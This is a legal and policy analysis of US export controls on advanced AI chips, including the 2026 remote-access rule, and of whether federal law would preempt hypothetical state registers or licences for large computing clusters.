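BIS defines controlled chips by performance, not name, so the controls can apply to TPUs as well as GPUs. Its main measure, total processing performance (TPP), is a chip's speed in trillions of dense operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The main threshold is 4,800, low enough to include some gaming cards. A separate test covers smaller chips that have a lot of computing power for their size.

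California's cluster threshold does not name a number format. TPP largely avoids this problem because it multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same for both. When the formats give different results, BIS uses the highest. NVIDIA's Rubin chip has a TPP of 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at 8 bits, so BIS uses 140,000.

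Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the recipient's location and on who ultimately owns it. The strictest rules apply to Macau, China and other countries under a US arms embargo, which BIS calls Country Group D:5. Since November 2023, these rules have also covered recipients elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in one of those places, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because BIS thinks smugglers may divert chips through those countries.

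| Who receives advanced AI chips | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A British company in Britain | Not usually |
| A Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes, since November 2026 |
| An American company's own data centre in Malaysia | Not for the location alone, if the exporter files the required reports |
| A Chinese company's subsidiary in Britain | Yes, since November 2023 |
| A company in China | Yes |
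| Any company inside the United States | No, even if its parent is Chinese |

BIS used to presume it would refuse licences for advanced chips going to China, but in January 2026 it moved to case-by-case decisions for some of them, including NVIDIA's H200. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include certified supply for American customers, third-party testing in the United States, and safeguards covering customer identity and remote access. A Chinese buyer of H200s may therefore face customer checks that no federal rule imposes on a company renting out the same chips in Ohio.

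### Chips that stay in the United States

BIS's regulations treat every item in the United States as "subject to" them. The agency therefore has jurisdiction over a chip in an Indiana data centre, but the owner needs no licence until someone sends the chip abroad. The Act defines an in-country transfer as a change within a *foreign* country, so the sale of a cluster from one American company to another is not one. An American developer can buy 100,000 chips, train a frontier model on them and sell them to another American company without telling BIS.

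Federal export controls apply to domestic activity in a few cases. A dealer in California may not sell chips to a local buyer if it knows that the buyer will smuggle them to China. BIS may also require a licence before an American company helps with weapons of mass destruction or works for certain foreign military intelligence services, even if all the work happens in the United States. In May 2025 BIS warned that this requirement could cover supplying computing power to train an AI model for such a purpose.

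The Act also treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export. A company might therefore need a licence to show a Chinese engineer the controlled designs of an advanced chip. Ordinary cloud computing does not count as such a release, because a customer who only runs programs on the chip does not receive its designs.

These exceptions depend on a foreign recipient, a foreign purpose or a planned illegal export. An American company that trains a dangerous model for American users would not fall under any of them. BIS can demand records when it investigates an export violation, but the Act creates no general register of the chips in the country. A state that adopted the hypothetical in-state register would therefore collect information that the federal government does not routinely hold.

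### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until recently, export controls covered selling chips abroad but not renting out time on them. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not import the newest NVIDIA chips could therefore rent them from a data centre in Malaysia.

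The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricted such access from 19 November 2026. The rule calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order replaced the older term. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

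The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the sender knows they will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another D:5 country or Macau. The requirement also covers servers that contain the chips, and related software and technology. BIS will decide applications case by case.

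#### Who must apply

Who must apply for a licence depends on when the Chinese customer becomes involved. Suppose a distributor plans to ship 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Japan. If it knows that a Chinese company will rent 1,000 of them, it must get a licence before shipping. If the data centre signs up the Chinese company a year later, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must apply, because the use of the chips has changed.

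If the customer was already using the chips before the rule appeared, the operator has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. An operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions". This changed the position that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had taken in May 2026, when its guidance said that genuine data centre operators who otherwise complied with its regulations did not have to stop their existing activities.

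"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a distributor cannot avoid the duty by choosing not to ask. The rule requires exporters and data centres to check their customers carefully, including who indirectly owns or controls them. That can be difficult when, for example, a customer in Singapore belongs to a holding company in the Cayman Islands.

American cloud companies must comply with federal export controls when they operate abroad. Such a company can send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a country licence if the exporter reports the shipment, but it would still need a licence to rent significant computing power there to a Chinese company.

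#### How BIS measures remote use

Computing power is "significant" when total access exceeds 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s, or 86 Rubin chips if BIS counts their 8-bit speed. At 40 per cent of rated speed, 760 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations.

The cluster threshold in the four hypothetical state laws equals 1.6 billion TPP, more than 130 times the federal threshold for Chinese customers abroad. A cluster of 760 H100s draws about 1.1 megawatts, so it would also fall far below the thresholds in New York and Texas.

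TPP measures speed, so the threshold depends on how much hardware a customer can use, not on how many operations it runs in total. A customer that ran 700 H100s all year would stay below the threshold, although it would do far more computing than one that rented 800 for a week. Cloud providers may also find it hard to say which chips a customer "has", because their software can move a job between machines.

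Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to each data centre or group of "linked" data centres, meaning sites that operate as a unified whole, sharing work and copying data. An operator therefore cannot give a Chinese customer 500 H100s at each of two linked sites and count them separately. But the limit appears to allow a customer to rent 700 from each of several unconnected providers. Training one large model across them would be slow, but the customer could use each provider's chips for separate experiments.

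The licence requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as those choosing products for shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption is reasonable in principle but hard to police, since a social media company can train a language model on the same chips. Even a provider that recognised a training job would need to know more about the customer's work to tell whether the job was producing a recommender or a chatbot.

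#### Why American data centres are outside the rule

The rule applies only when someone exports, re-exports or transfers chips. A delivery from a warehouse in Nevada to a data centre in Texas is none of these, so the rule does not cover it, even though the text refers to data centres "wherever located".

Chinese companies rent chips in the United States. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, cites a report from the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative, which estimates that about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American AI chips is through US data centres. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, probably accounts for most of that. The report estimates that by the end of 2026 ByteDance will rent the equivalent of about 60,000 of NVIDIA's top Blackwell chips from American cloud companies, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000.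 A B200, the standard Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000, so even 10,000 of them would be 30 times the threshold that applies abroad.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. If he is right, the location of the data centre should not matter much either. A defender of the rule could answer that the US government can watch a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Malaysia. Rogelberg reports that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, thinks Chinese companies probably prefer other countries for this reason. Some of ByteDance's rentals may serve TikTok's US business, in which it still has a 19.9 per cent stake, rather than ByteDance's AI research.

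The Act is probably the main obstacle to including American data centres. It lets BIS regulate the movement of chips, and changes in their use within a foreign country. When a data centre in Malaysia takes on a new Chinese customer, BIS can describe that as a change in use there, but it cannot apply this reasoning to a data centre in Virginia. The foreign part of the rule may also be open to argument, because BIS said for years that cloud computing was outside its regulations. Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's statements about the legality of earlier deployments "significant but contestable". BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

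### Past attempts to monitor American clusters

#### The 2023 order and the proposed reporting rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, came closest to creating a national register of large computing clusters. It directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The hypothetical in-state register would collect nearly the same facts.

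The order defined a large cluster by the same networking and computing speeds as California's later SB 1047, but included only machines in a single data centre. Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations also had to report their plans, security measures and safety test results.

The order drew its authority from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government gather information about industrial capacity. Critics argued that Congress had not meant the act for the continuing supervision of commercial AI. Supporters could reply that officials need to know the country's computing capacity to plan for defence. That argument is stronger for a list of computing clusters than for a demand for safety tests.

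In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make the reports regular. A company would have had to notify the agency each quarter if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent questions for the company to answer within 30 days. The agency expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies at first.

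The proposal raised the networking speed in the cluster definition from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It also said to count operations "without sparsity", but still did not specify a number format.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and BIS never finalized the proposed rule. A future president could issue a similar order if Congress keeps the relevant powers of the Defense Production Act in force.

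#### Identity checks for foreign cloud customers

The federal government has also considered requiring cloud providers to check their customers' identities. Trump began this effort in January 2021 with Executive Order 13984, which responded to foreign hackers who rented American servers to hide their attacks. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules under the order that would have covered US cloud providers and their foreign resellers.

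Providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department could have restricted or banned accounts for particular foreign customers or customers from particular places.

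The proposed checks were for foreign customers, but providers would have had to collect enough information from every customer to determine who was foreign. Providers would not have had to report American customers' training runs. California's SB 1047 would have required much of the same information, but from very large customers of any nationality.

In 2025, Trump revoked Biden's instruction to include AI training reports but left his own 2021 order in place. No final rule is known to exist. Unless the department issues one, a state that wants identity checks for large domestic clusters will have no federal system to copy or join.

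#### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's last major chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), covered exports to the whole world. It expanded controls on chips and added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Hughes Hubbard & Reed (2025) compared the rule to wartime rationing. A group of close allies had almost unlimited access to chips, China and other embargoed countries had none, and dozens of other countries faced national caps on their total computing power.

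The rule would also have influenced where American companies built. One way to get general permission to install chips abroad was to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. A company that built only at home could ignore this condition, since it didn't need the export permission. Similarly, a developer could train and use a model in the United States without permission but would have needed a licence to send its weights to many countries.

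Companies and foreign governments protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. The federal government therefore no longer controls exports of model weights as a separate category, and the national caps are gone too.

### Bills before Congress

#### Chip provisions in the defence bill

Congress is close to tightening the export controls through its annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. The bill now includes three measures on chips and the machines that make them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

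The AI Overwatch Act would stop NVIDIA and other companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Under the act, BIS could not license those sales, even if the President wanted it to. The Match Act concerns chipmaking equipment, so it matters less for state laws on computing.

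As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before export, and would require exporters to report signs of diversion or tampering. One possible method of verifying location is to measure how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a trusted server. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick response proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server.

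A manufacturer might put this feature in every chip to avoid making separate versions for export. Owners of American clusters could then use it to prove where their chips are, but the bill as introduced would not require them to. A state that registers chips could ask for this proof, although data centre owners have little reason to lie about where their chips are.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), the bill was due before the House Rules Committee the next day, with final votes in both chambers to follow. Its three measures on chip exports to China were therefore not yet law as of 9 December 2026, though Bloomberg expected Congress to pass them within days.

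#### Remote access and frontier models

The Remote Access Security Act would do more to change the line between foreign and domestic use, because it would let BIS control remote access by foreign persons under the Export Control Reform Act. BIS could then act even when no chip moved, so it could probably require a cloud company in Virginia to get a licence before renting computing power to ByteDance. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22. The Senate is not known to have passed it, and it is not among the three measures that news reports name in the defence bill. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

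Bills on frontier models have made less progress. The closest known proposal to a federal model registry is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a Department of Energy testing programme and supply information on request, including code and model weights. A developer that released a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

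This would work much like a licence for release, but a developer would not need permission to build a cluster or train a model. The bill has not become law and will lapse in January unless Congress acts.

### What federal law leaves open

The table below compares the federal rules in force with measures a state might want to add. Existing federal law could displace some of these measures, and Congress could expressly bar them.

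| Activity | Federal rule as of 9 December 2026 | Gap a state might fill |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting advanced AI chips | Licence required for many countries and for companies with a parent in China, another D:5 country or Macau | None of practical use |
| Supplying computing power to Chinese companies from data centres abroad | Licence required for the chips if access exceeds 12 million TPP, except for commercial recommender systems | None of practical use |
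| Renting computing power to Chinese companies inside the United States | No general licence requirement or identity check | Identity checks, or the foreign-customer ban |
| Renting a large cluster to an American customer | No identity check | Checks like those in California's SB 1047 |
| Selling chips within the United States | No licence, unless the seller knows of a planned illegal export | Records of large sales and resales |
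| Owning a large cluster | No registration, since Trump revoked the 2023 order | The in-state register |
| Training a frontier model | No general licence or report | The in-state licence, usage reports, or a cap like the one in California's SB 27 |
| Selling a model in the United States | No licence for the training behind it | The out-of-state rule |

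## Whether existing federal law displaces a state scheme

Congress can displace state law by implication, and it can decide that an activity should stay unregulated. States are therefore not automatically free to create a register or training licence for large American clusters just because no federal one exists. Under current federal statutes, a state register would probably survive. A state training licence would face a more serious challenge, though the state would still have the better argument.

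### The tests for preemption

Preemption can be express or implied, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Federal Preemption* (2019). When preemption is express, the court mainly has to decide what the words of the federal statute or regulation cover. If Congress barred states from licensing the training of AI models, for example, the in-state licence would be void, but the in-state register would probably stand because it does not require anyone to ask for permission.

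Courts can find field preemption even when a federal statute has no express preemption clause. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court said that courts may infer it from federal rules so pervasive that they leave states no room to regulate, or from a federal interest so dominant that it excludes state law on the same subject. Where federal law occupies a field, a state law in that field is void even if it is identical to the federal rule.

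Conflict preemption has two tests. Under the impossibility test, federal law displaces a state law if nobody could obey both. Such conflicts are rare and fairly easy to recognise. Under the obstacle test, federal law displaces a state law that obstructs "the full purposes and objectives of Congress". This test gives judges more discretion, because they must decide what Congress was trying to achieve and how much interference is too much.

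Courts start by assuming that Congress did not mean to displace the states' historic police powers unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". A state would argue that this presumption applies because its law regulates a dangerous industrial activity inside its borders. A challenger would reply that advanced computing is a matter of national security and that states have no tradition of regulating it.

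### The argument against a register

A company that wanted to strike down the in-state register would have to argue roughly as follows:

1. Congress regulates advanced chips to protect national security.
2. Congress meant that regulation to be exclusive.
3. A state register enters the same field, or obstructs what Congress is trying to do there.

The company could still win if the court rejects its exclusivity argument, because a state law that obstructs federal policy is void even in a field that both governments may regulate.

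The claim about national security is true of exports. The Export Control Reform Act's *Statement of policy* says that the government should use export controls "only to the extent necessary" to keep items from strengthening other countries' militaries in ways that harm American security, or to serve foreign policy and international obligations. The operative section, *Authority of the President*, lets officials use its powers "only in furtherance of" the listed objectives. These provisions mostly don't apply to a cluster that stays in Ohio and serves American customers.

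Exclusive federal authority is harder to establish. No known clause in the Act bars states from regulating computing hardware. The same 2018 legislation expressly displaces state laws on foreign boycotts, so its drafters could have written a similar clause for hardware had they wanted one.

The challenger's best reply is that few federal interests are as dominant as national security. But the interest has to dominate a particular subject, and the subject here is exports. Federal export controls also cover certain machine tools, chemicals and disease organisms, yet states regulate the factories and laboratories that use them. If putting an item on the export control list gave the federal government sole authority over its use within the United States, states would lose much of their power to regulate chemical plants.

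The register would also do little to obstruct export policy, because it would not restrict where a cluster's chips could go. A challenger might fairly object that publishing the register would help foreign spies or saboteurs choose targets, though Epoch AI already maps the largest sites. The objection is weak if the state holds the register without publishing it.

### When a federal register already exists

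The Supreme Court has struck down state registration rules twice. Both cases concerned the registration of foreign citizens, and in both the federal government had its own register.

In *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court compared a Pennsylvania law with a federal one that Congress passed a year later.

| | Pennsylvania, 1939 | Federal government, 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to register | Most foreign citizens aged 18 or over | Foreign citizens aged 14 or over |
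| How often | Every year, for a $1 fee | Once |
| Identity card | Carried at all times and shown to police on demand | None required |
| Use of the records | State officials sent a classified list to the motor police | Secret unless federal officials approved their release |
| Maximum penalty for not registering | $100 fine and 60 days in jail | $1,000 fine and six months in prison, only for wilful failure |

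Members of Congress had argued for years about registration, and many thought compulsory identity cards were its most oppressive feature. The 1940 law left them out. Pennsylvania's law would have required them for everyone it covered and given police access to the kind of information that Congress had made secret. The Court concluded that Congress had created a "single integrated and all-embracing system", and that states could neither cut it back nor add to it.

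The Court considered it important that the treatment of foreign citizens affects relations with their governments, and that one state's mistake can cause trouble for the whole country. It also gave weight to the effect of registration on personal freedom, and put such laws in a different category from laws about labels on cans. In a footnote, it accepted that states may still regulate local matters that Congress has purposely left unregulated, such as the seaworthiness of a tug's hull.

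Three justices dissented. Justice Harlan Stone called "occupying the field" a vague formula, because every federal statute occupies some field and a court has to find that field's boundaries in the statute's text. He thought registering twice was no harder than filing separate state and federal tax returns.

Arizona tried to avoid Pennsylvania's mistake by copying federal law. Its 2010 statute made it a state crime to violate the federal duty to register and carry proof of registration. The Congressional Research Service's *Arizona v. United States* (2012) emphasises that copying federal law did not protect the state law from preemption. The U.S. Supreme Court objected that Arizona could have prosecuted people whom federal officials had chosen not to prosecute. Arizona had also ruled out probation, which federal law allowed.

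The in-state register differs from both laws because there is no federal register of computing clusters for it to duplicate. It also imposes duties on the owners of very large machines, so it raises little concern about personal liberty. It could still affect foreign relations, but a rule that treats a Chinese-owned cluster in Nevada the same as an American-owned one is unlikely to cause a diplomatic dispute.

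A closer comparison is a 1971 California law that penalised employers for hiring people without lawful residence. The Court upheld it in 1976 because the federal government then had only "a peripheral concern" with the subject. Federal interest in who owns a domestic cluster is also peripheral. Congress later passed a detailed law on hiring unauthorised workers, and states lost much of their freedom to regulate it.

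A later federal law could displace a state chip register, as it did Pennsylvania's alien register in *Hines*, even if the state acted first. If BIS had finalized its 2024 proposal for quarterly reports on large clusters, a company could have argued that the federal reports displaced any state register. The argument would have been weaker than in *Hines*, because the proposal covered few companies and BIS did not describe its reports as a complete system. It would have been strongest if BIS had promised to keep the reports confidential and the state had published the same information.

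A state would be on weaker ground if it made violating federal export rules a state crime, for example by punishing a dealer for selling chips that the dealer knew were bound for China without a federal licence. The state's only defence would then be the one Arizona raised. The Court narrowed that part of *Arizona* in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), where it allowed Kansas to prosecute identity theft that overlapped with federal immigration offences. It said that upsetting federal officials' enforcement priorities was not enough to displace state law. But Kansas was applying an ordinary fraud law, whereas a state export crime would concern a subject that Congress has given to BIS.

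### The nuclear cases and a state's purpose

Nuclear power is a closer match for AI than immigration is, because it is a dangerous technology that the federal government both promotes and controls. In nuclear cases, the Supreme Court has twice let states stop an activity altogether.

In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. Two utilities sued, and the federal government supported them. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban. The Court held that the federal government had sole control of nuclear safety, but that states kept their usual authority over the need for a plant and its cost.

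California's ban could have been classed as a safety rule or an economic one, since nuclear waste is both dangerous and expensive. A moratorium "grounded in safety concerns" would have been void. But a committee of the state legislature had called the waste problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related", and the Court accepted this explanation. It declined to search for a hidden motive, partly because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons. It also noted that California could have stopped the plants by refusing each one on economic grounds.

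This encourages a state to word its law carefully, but careful wording will not always prevent preemption. The Court said that California could not regulate the construction or operation of a nuclear plant, even for reasons other than safety, because doing so would directly conflict with the federal regulator's powers.

Virginia banned uranium mining. A company that wanted to mine a deposit near Coles Hill argued that the state's real concern was radiation from processing the ore and storing the waste, which federal law regulates. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), but no opinion had a majority.

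| Opinion | Justices | View of the state's purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch | 3 | Courts should generally look at what a state did, and avoid hunting for hidden motives |
| Ginsburg | 3 | The purpose is irrelevant here because federal law leaves mining on private land unregulated, but Gorsuch's wider criticism went too far |
| Roberts, dissenting | 3 | A state may not use a ban on one activity as a way to regulate the safety of another that federal law controls |

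SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* concludes that the decision gave no clear answer on the role of a state's purpose. That is right for activities close to federal regulation, but six justices agreed that the state's purpose did not matter for activities that federal law leaves alone. The Court's membership has changed since, so a future majority might draw the line elsewhere.

The federal regulator's authority over uranium begins only once someone removes it from the ground. Similarly, BIS's authority to license ordinary commercial use of a chip usually depends on an export or a change of use abroad. Training a model in Texas for American customers is therefore more like mining uranium in Virginia than building a nuclear plant in California. A state could say openly that it wanted to prevent catastrophic accidents, because no federal statute gives an agency sole control over the safety of AI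 training.

The state's purpose would matter more if the law came near export control. If the in-state register had a preamble about keeping American chips out of Chinese hands and required each owner to list foreign customers and past resales, a court would have good reason to ask whether the state was running its own export policy. The register would be safer from preemption if it required information only about machines inside the state and its stated purpose was to help emergency officials locate them.

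### Whether federal silence bars state rules

President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring companies to report large computing clusters. Under two Supreme Court cases, a company would have a weak argument that the revocation was a choice to leave companies free from reporting, and that states must respect that choice.

The first case arose from the oil crisis of the 1970s. In 1973 Congress gave the President authority to control petroleum prices, which expired in 1981. In 1986 Puerto Rico required 15 days' notice of price increases and limited wholesalers' profits. Oil companies sued, arguing that Congress had replaced price controls with a free market that no local government could disturb.

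In *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. ISLA Petroleum* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument without dissent. Members of Congress may well have hoped for a free market, but "unenacted approvals, beliefs, and desires are not laws". Preemption must rest on a federal statute or a provision of the Constitution, so it did not survive the statute's repeal.

The other case arose from the Coast Guard's 1990 decision not to require guards on motorboat propellers, which followed an 18-month inquiry by a subcommittee of its advisory council. Five years later Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a boat and died when its unguarded propeller struck her. Her husband sued the manufacturer under Illinois law, and the company argued that the Coast Guard's decision barred the suit.

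In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards on boat motors did not block a state lawsuit over a missing guard. The Coast Guard had found too little evidence to justify a national rule, but it had not decided that guards were unsafe or that states should not require them. The Court contrasted this with *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), in which federal officials had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices, and a state-law duty to install airbags would have taken that choice away.

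*Sprietsma* gives states only limited help because it concerned a claim for damages, which the boating statute expressly preserved, and the same statute restricted state regulations on boat equipment. But its reasoning about the agency's inaction applies to Biden's order. BIS never finished the reporting rule, and Trump's revocation only removed the federal duty. Trump described earlier federal AI policies as barriers to innovation, but a president's objection to a rule does not prohibit states from adopting one unless a statute gives the objection that effect.

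Federal silence can displace state law when it forms part of a larger plan. In *ISLA* the Supreme Court said that a comprehensive federal scheme can deliberately leave part of its subject without controls, and that states may not then fill the gap. Arizona's law, for example, made it a crime for people without work authorisation to seek or do paid work, while federal law punished mainly their employers. Congress had considered and rejected criminal penalties for workers, which a commission it had set up called "unnecessary and unworkable". The Court treated that history as a decision that Arizona could not reverse.

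A challenger would need similar evidence that Congress, while writing the export statute, chose to keep domestic clusters free from registration. No such evidence is known. Several federal bills on frontier models have stalled, but a bill can stall for many reasons, and in the California nuclear case the Court said it was rightly reluctant to infer anything from Congress's failure to act.

That case also shows how a rejected proposal can help a state. While the lawsuit was pending, the Senate approved wording that would have declared California's waste condition satisfied. The House removed the wording, and the manager of the House bill said the purpose of removing it was to avoid preemption. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to read the final statute as if it still contained that wording.

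The federal government's position may influence a court, but it does not decide the outcome. In the two silence cases, the U.S. government's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioners* in *ISLA* and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner* in *Sprietsma* opposed preemption, and the government's side won both times. The government supported preemption in both nuclear cases and lost. The Trump administration would probably side with a company challenging a state AI law, and its support would help the company most if the government could name a federal programme that the law was disrupting.

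### Why a licence is more exposed than a register

The in-state licence would give a challenger a better obstacle argument, because it could stop a training run that federal law allows. The Export Control Reform Act includes a policy of maintaining American leadership in science and technology. A company that was refused a licence to train a frontier model could argue that the state was undermining that leadership and giving China an advantage.

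The state would answer that this policy concerns export controls, which federal officials should not make so strict that American companies fall behind. It does not promise any company permission to train a model. The state could also rely on the nuclear precedent. Promoting nuclear power was a primary purpose of the Atomic Energy Act, yet the U.S. Supreme Court let California stop new plants because Congress had not meant to promote it "at all costs".

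The comparison is imperfect because the Atomic Energy Act expressly preserved state authority over electricity, and the export statute has no known equivalent for computing. The challenger could therefore argue that Congress left states less room to regulate computing, but would still have to explain how a law about exports took away a power that states already had. A court would probably uphold the licence against a preemption challenge, though this is less certain than for the register.

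The answer would change if Congress created a federal licence for frontier training. A state might then refuse, on safety grounds, a training run that a federal agency had approved as safe. In the nuclear case, the Court said that a state safety judgment of that kind would conflict directly with the federal regulator's. Congress could avoid this conflict by setting a minimum standard and letting states add to it.

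California's SB 27 falls between the two, because its cap on research computing would restrict conduct without having the state decide on individual training runs. Existing export law does not regulate how American developers divide their domestic computing between research and customers, so the field preemption argument is weak here too.

The cap might come closer to conflicting with federal law when a developer has clusters abroad. Suppose BIS licensed a company to send 50,000 chips to its own data centre in Malaysia, where it planned to use them for research. If the cap counts foreign clusters, it might force the company to use some of those chips for customers instead. The company could still comply with both governments, since an export licence permits a shipment but does not require the company to use the chips for research. The company would have a stronger obstacle argument if BIS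 had granted the licence because the chips were for the company's own research.

SB 27's wider powers carry more legal risk. Mowshowitz thinks they might allow absolute capability limits, which a developer could not satisfy by growing larger. A challenger would argue that such a limit lets one state set the pace of a national industry. Under current statutes, that is mainly a Commerce Clause argument, but it would become a preemption argument if Congress passed a law to speed up AI development. The draft federal bill that Newsweek describes would expressly preempt such laws.

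### When a company could not obey both governments

Overlapping reporting requirements do not make it impossible to comply with both federal and state law. If the federal government revived its quarterly reporting requirement, a developer could file those reports and also publish the monthly reports that SB 27 would require. The two governments might count operations differently, which would be expensive and confusing, but the developer could do both calculations.

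The export statute's confidentiality rule restricts what federal officials may release from a company's licence application, but it does not generally stop the company from giving its own business records to a state. Federal and state requirements would conflict if BIS made secrecy a condition of a particular licence and a state demanded the same facts.

Technical information could also cause a problem because the export rules cover showing controlled technology to foreign citizens, even within the United States. If a state register asked for detailed designs of the hardware that connects a cluster's chips, and the official reviewing them was a Chinese citizen, the company might need a federal licence before sharing the designs. The state could easily avoid this by assigning another official or by not asking for the designs. The in-state register would not ask for them.

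Classified work presents the clearest conflict between federal and state law. If a developer trained a model for a defence agency and the amount of computing power was classified, publishing that amount could be a federal crime, but omitting it could violate a state law that required complete figures. California's existing SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law. SB 27 would need a similar exception for its monthly reports.

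A federal order to carry out work could directly conflict with a state licensing requirement. The Defense Production Act has long allowed the President to make companies give defence contracts priority. If the government used that power to order a training run by a fixed date, and the state refused a licence for it, the company could not obey both, and the federal order would prevail.

In all these cases, federal law would displace the state rule only as far as the two conflict. A court could order the state to accept a report with the classified figure removed, or to let the federally ordered run proceed, and leave the rest of the law in force.

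## Federal attempts to bar state AI laws

Because existing federal statutes leave states broad power to regulate AI, opponents of state AI laws have turned to the President and Congress for new limits. President Trump signed an executive order against such laws in December 2025, and a draft House bill of June 2026 would bar some of them for three years. As of 9 December 2026, neither had displaced any state rule on computing hardware. The order could not do so by itself, but the draft bill, if enacted, would void a state licence requirement for AI training.

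### The December 2025 executive order

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, calls for a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI. It gives federal agencies and advisers six main tasks (Federal Register, 2025).

| Task | Deadline | Possible effect on a state hardware law |
|---|---|---|
| The Justice Department sets up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws | 30 days | The task force could sue over any of them |
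| The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state AI laws | 90 days | A listed law becomes a candidate for a lawsuit |
| The Commerce Department adds conditions to broadband grants | 90 days | A state with a listed law could lose money |
| The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the list | A standard might conflict with the monthly reports in California's SB 27 |
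| The Federal Trade Commission explains when federal law displaces state rules that make AI models alter truthful outputs | 90 days | None, since hardware laws do not regulate outputs |
| Two presidential advisers recommend legislation to Congress | None | The recommendation must leave out most laws on computing infrastructure |

The exception for computing infrastructure applies only to the recommendation to Congress, which may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state AI laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms". *US state lawmakers try to tackle rising costs of data center building* (Miller, 2025) called the exception good news for legislators planning data centre bills, but it does not stop the task force from suing over a computing law or the Commerce Department from listing one.

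The in-state register and the foreign-customer ban fit the exception well because both are laws about computing infrastructure. The in-state licence fits less well because officials could describe it as a law about training models, and the out-of-state rule barely concerns infrastructure at all. The phrase about permitting is awkward, but it probably lets the advisers propose faster permits for all kinds of construction, even where that would override state rules on data centres. If so, New York's pause on permits would have less protection than a register.

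An executive order directs the executive branch. It can displace state law only if a statute or the Constitution gives the President power over the subject, and no known statute lets the President cancel state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, contends that no president or agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). EPIC's claim about agencies is too broad, because a regulation within an agency's authority displaces conflicting state law.

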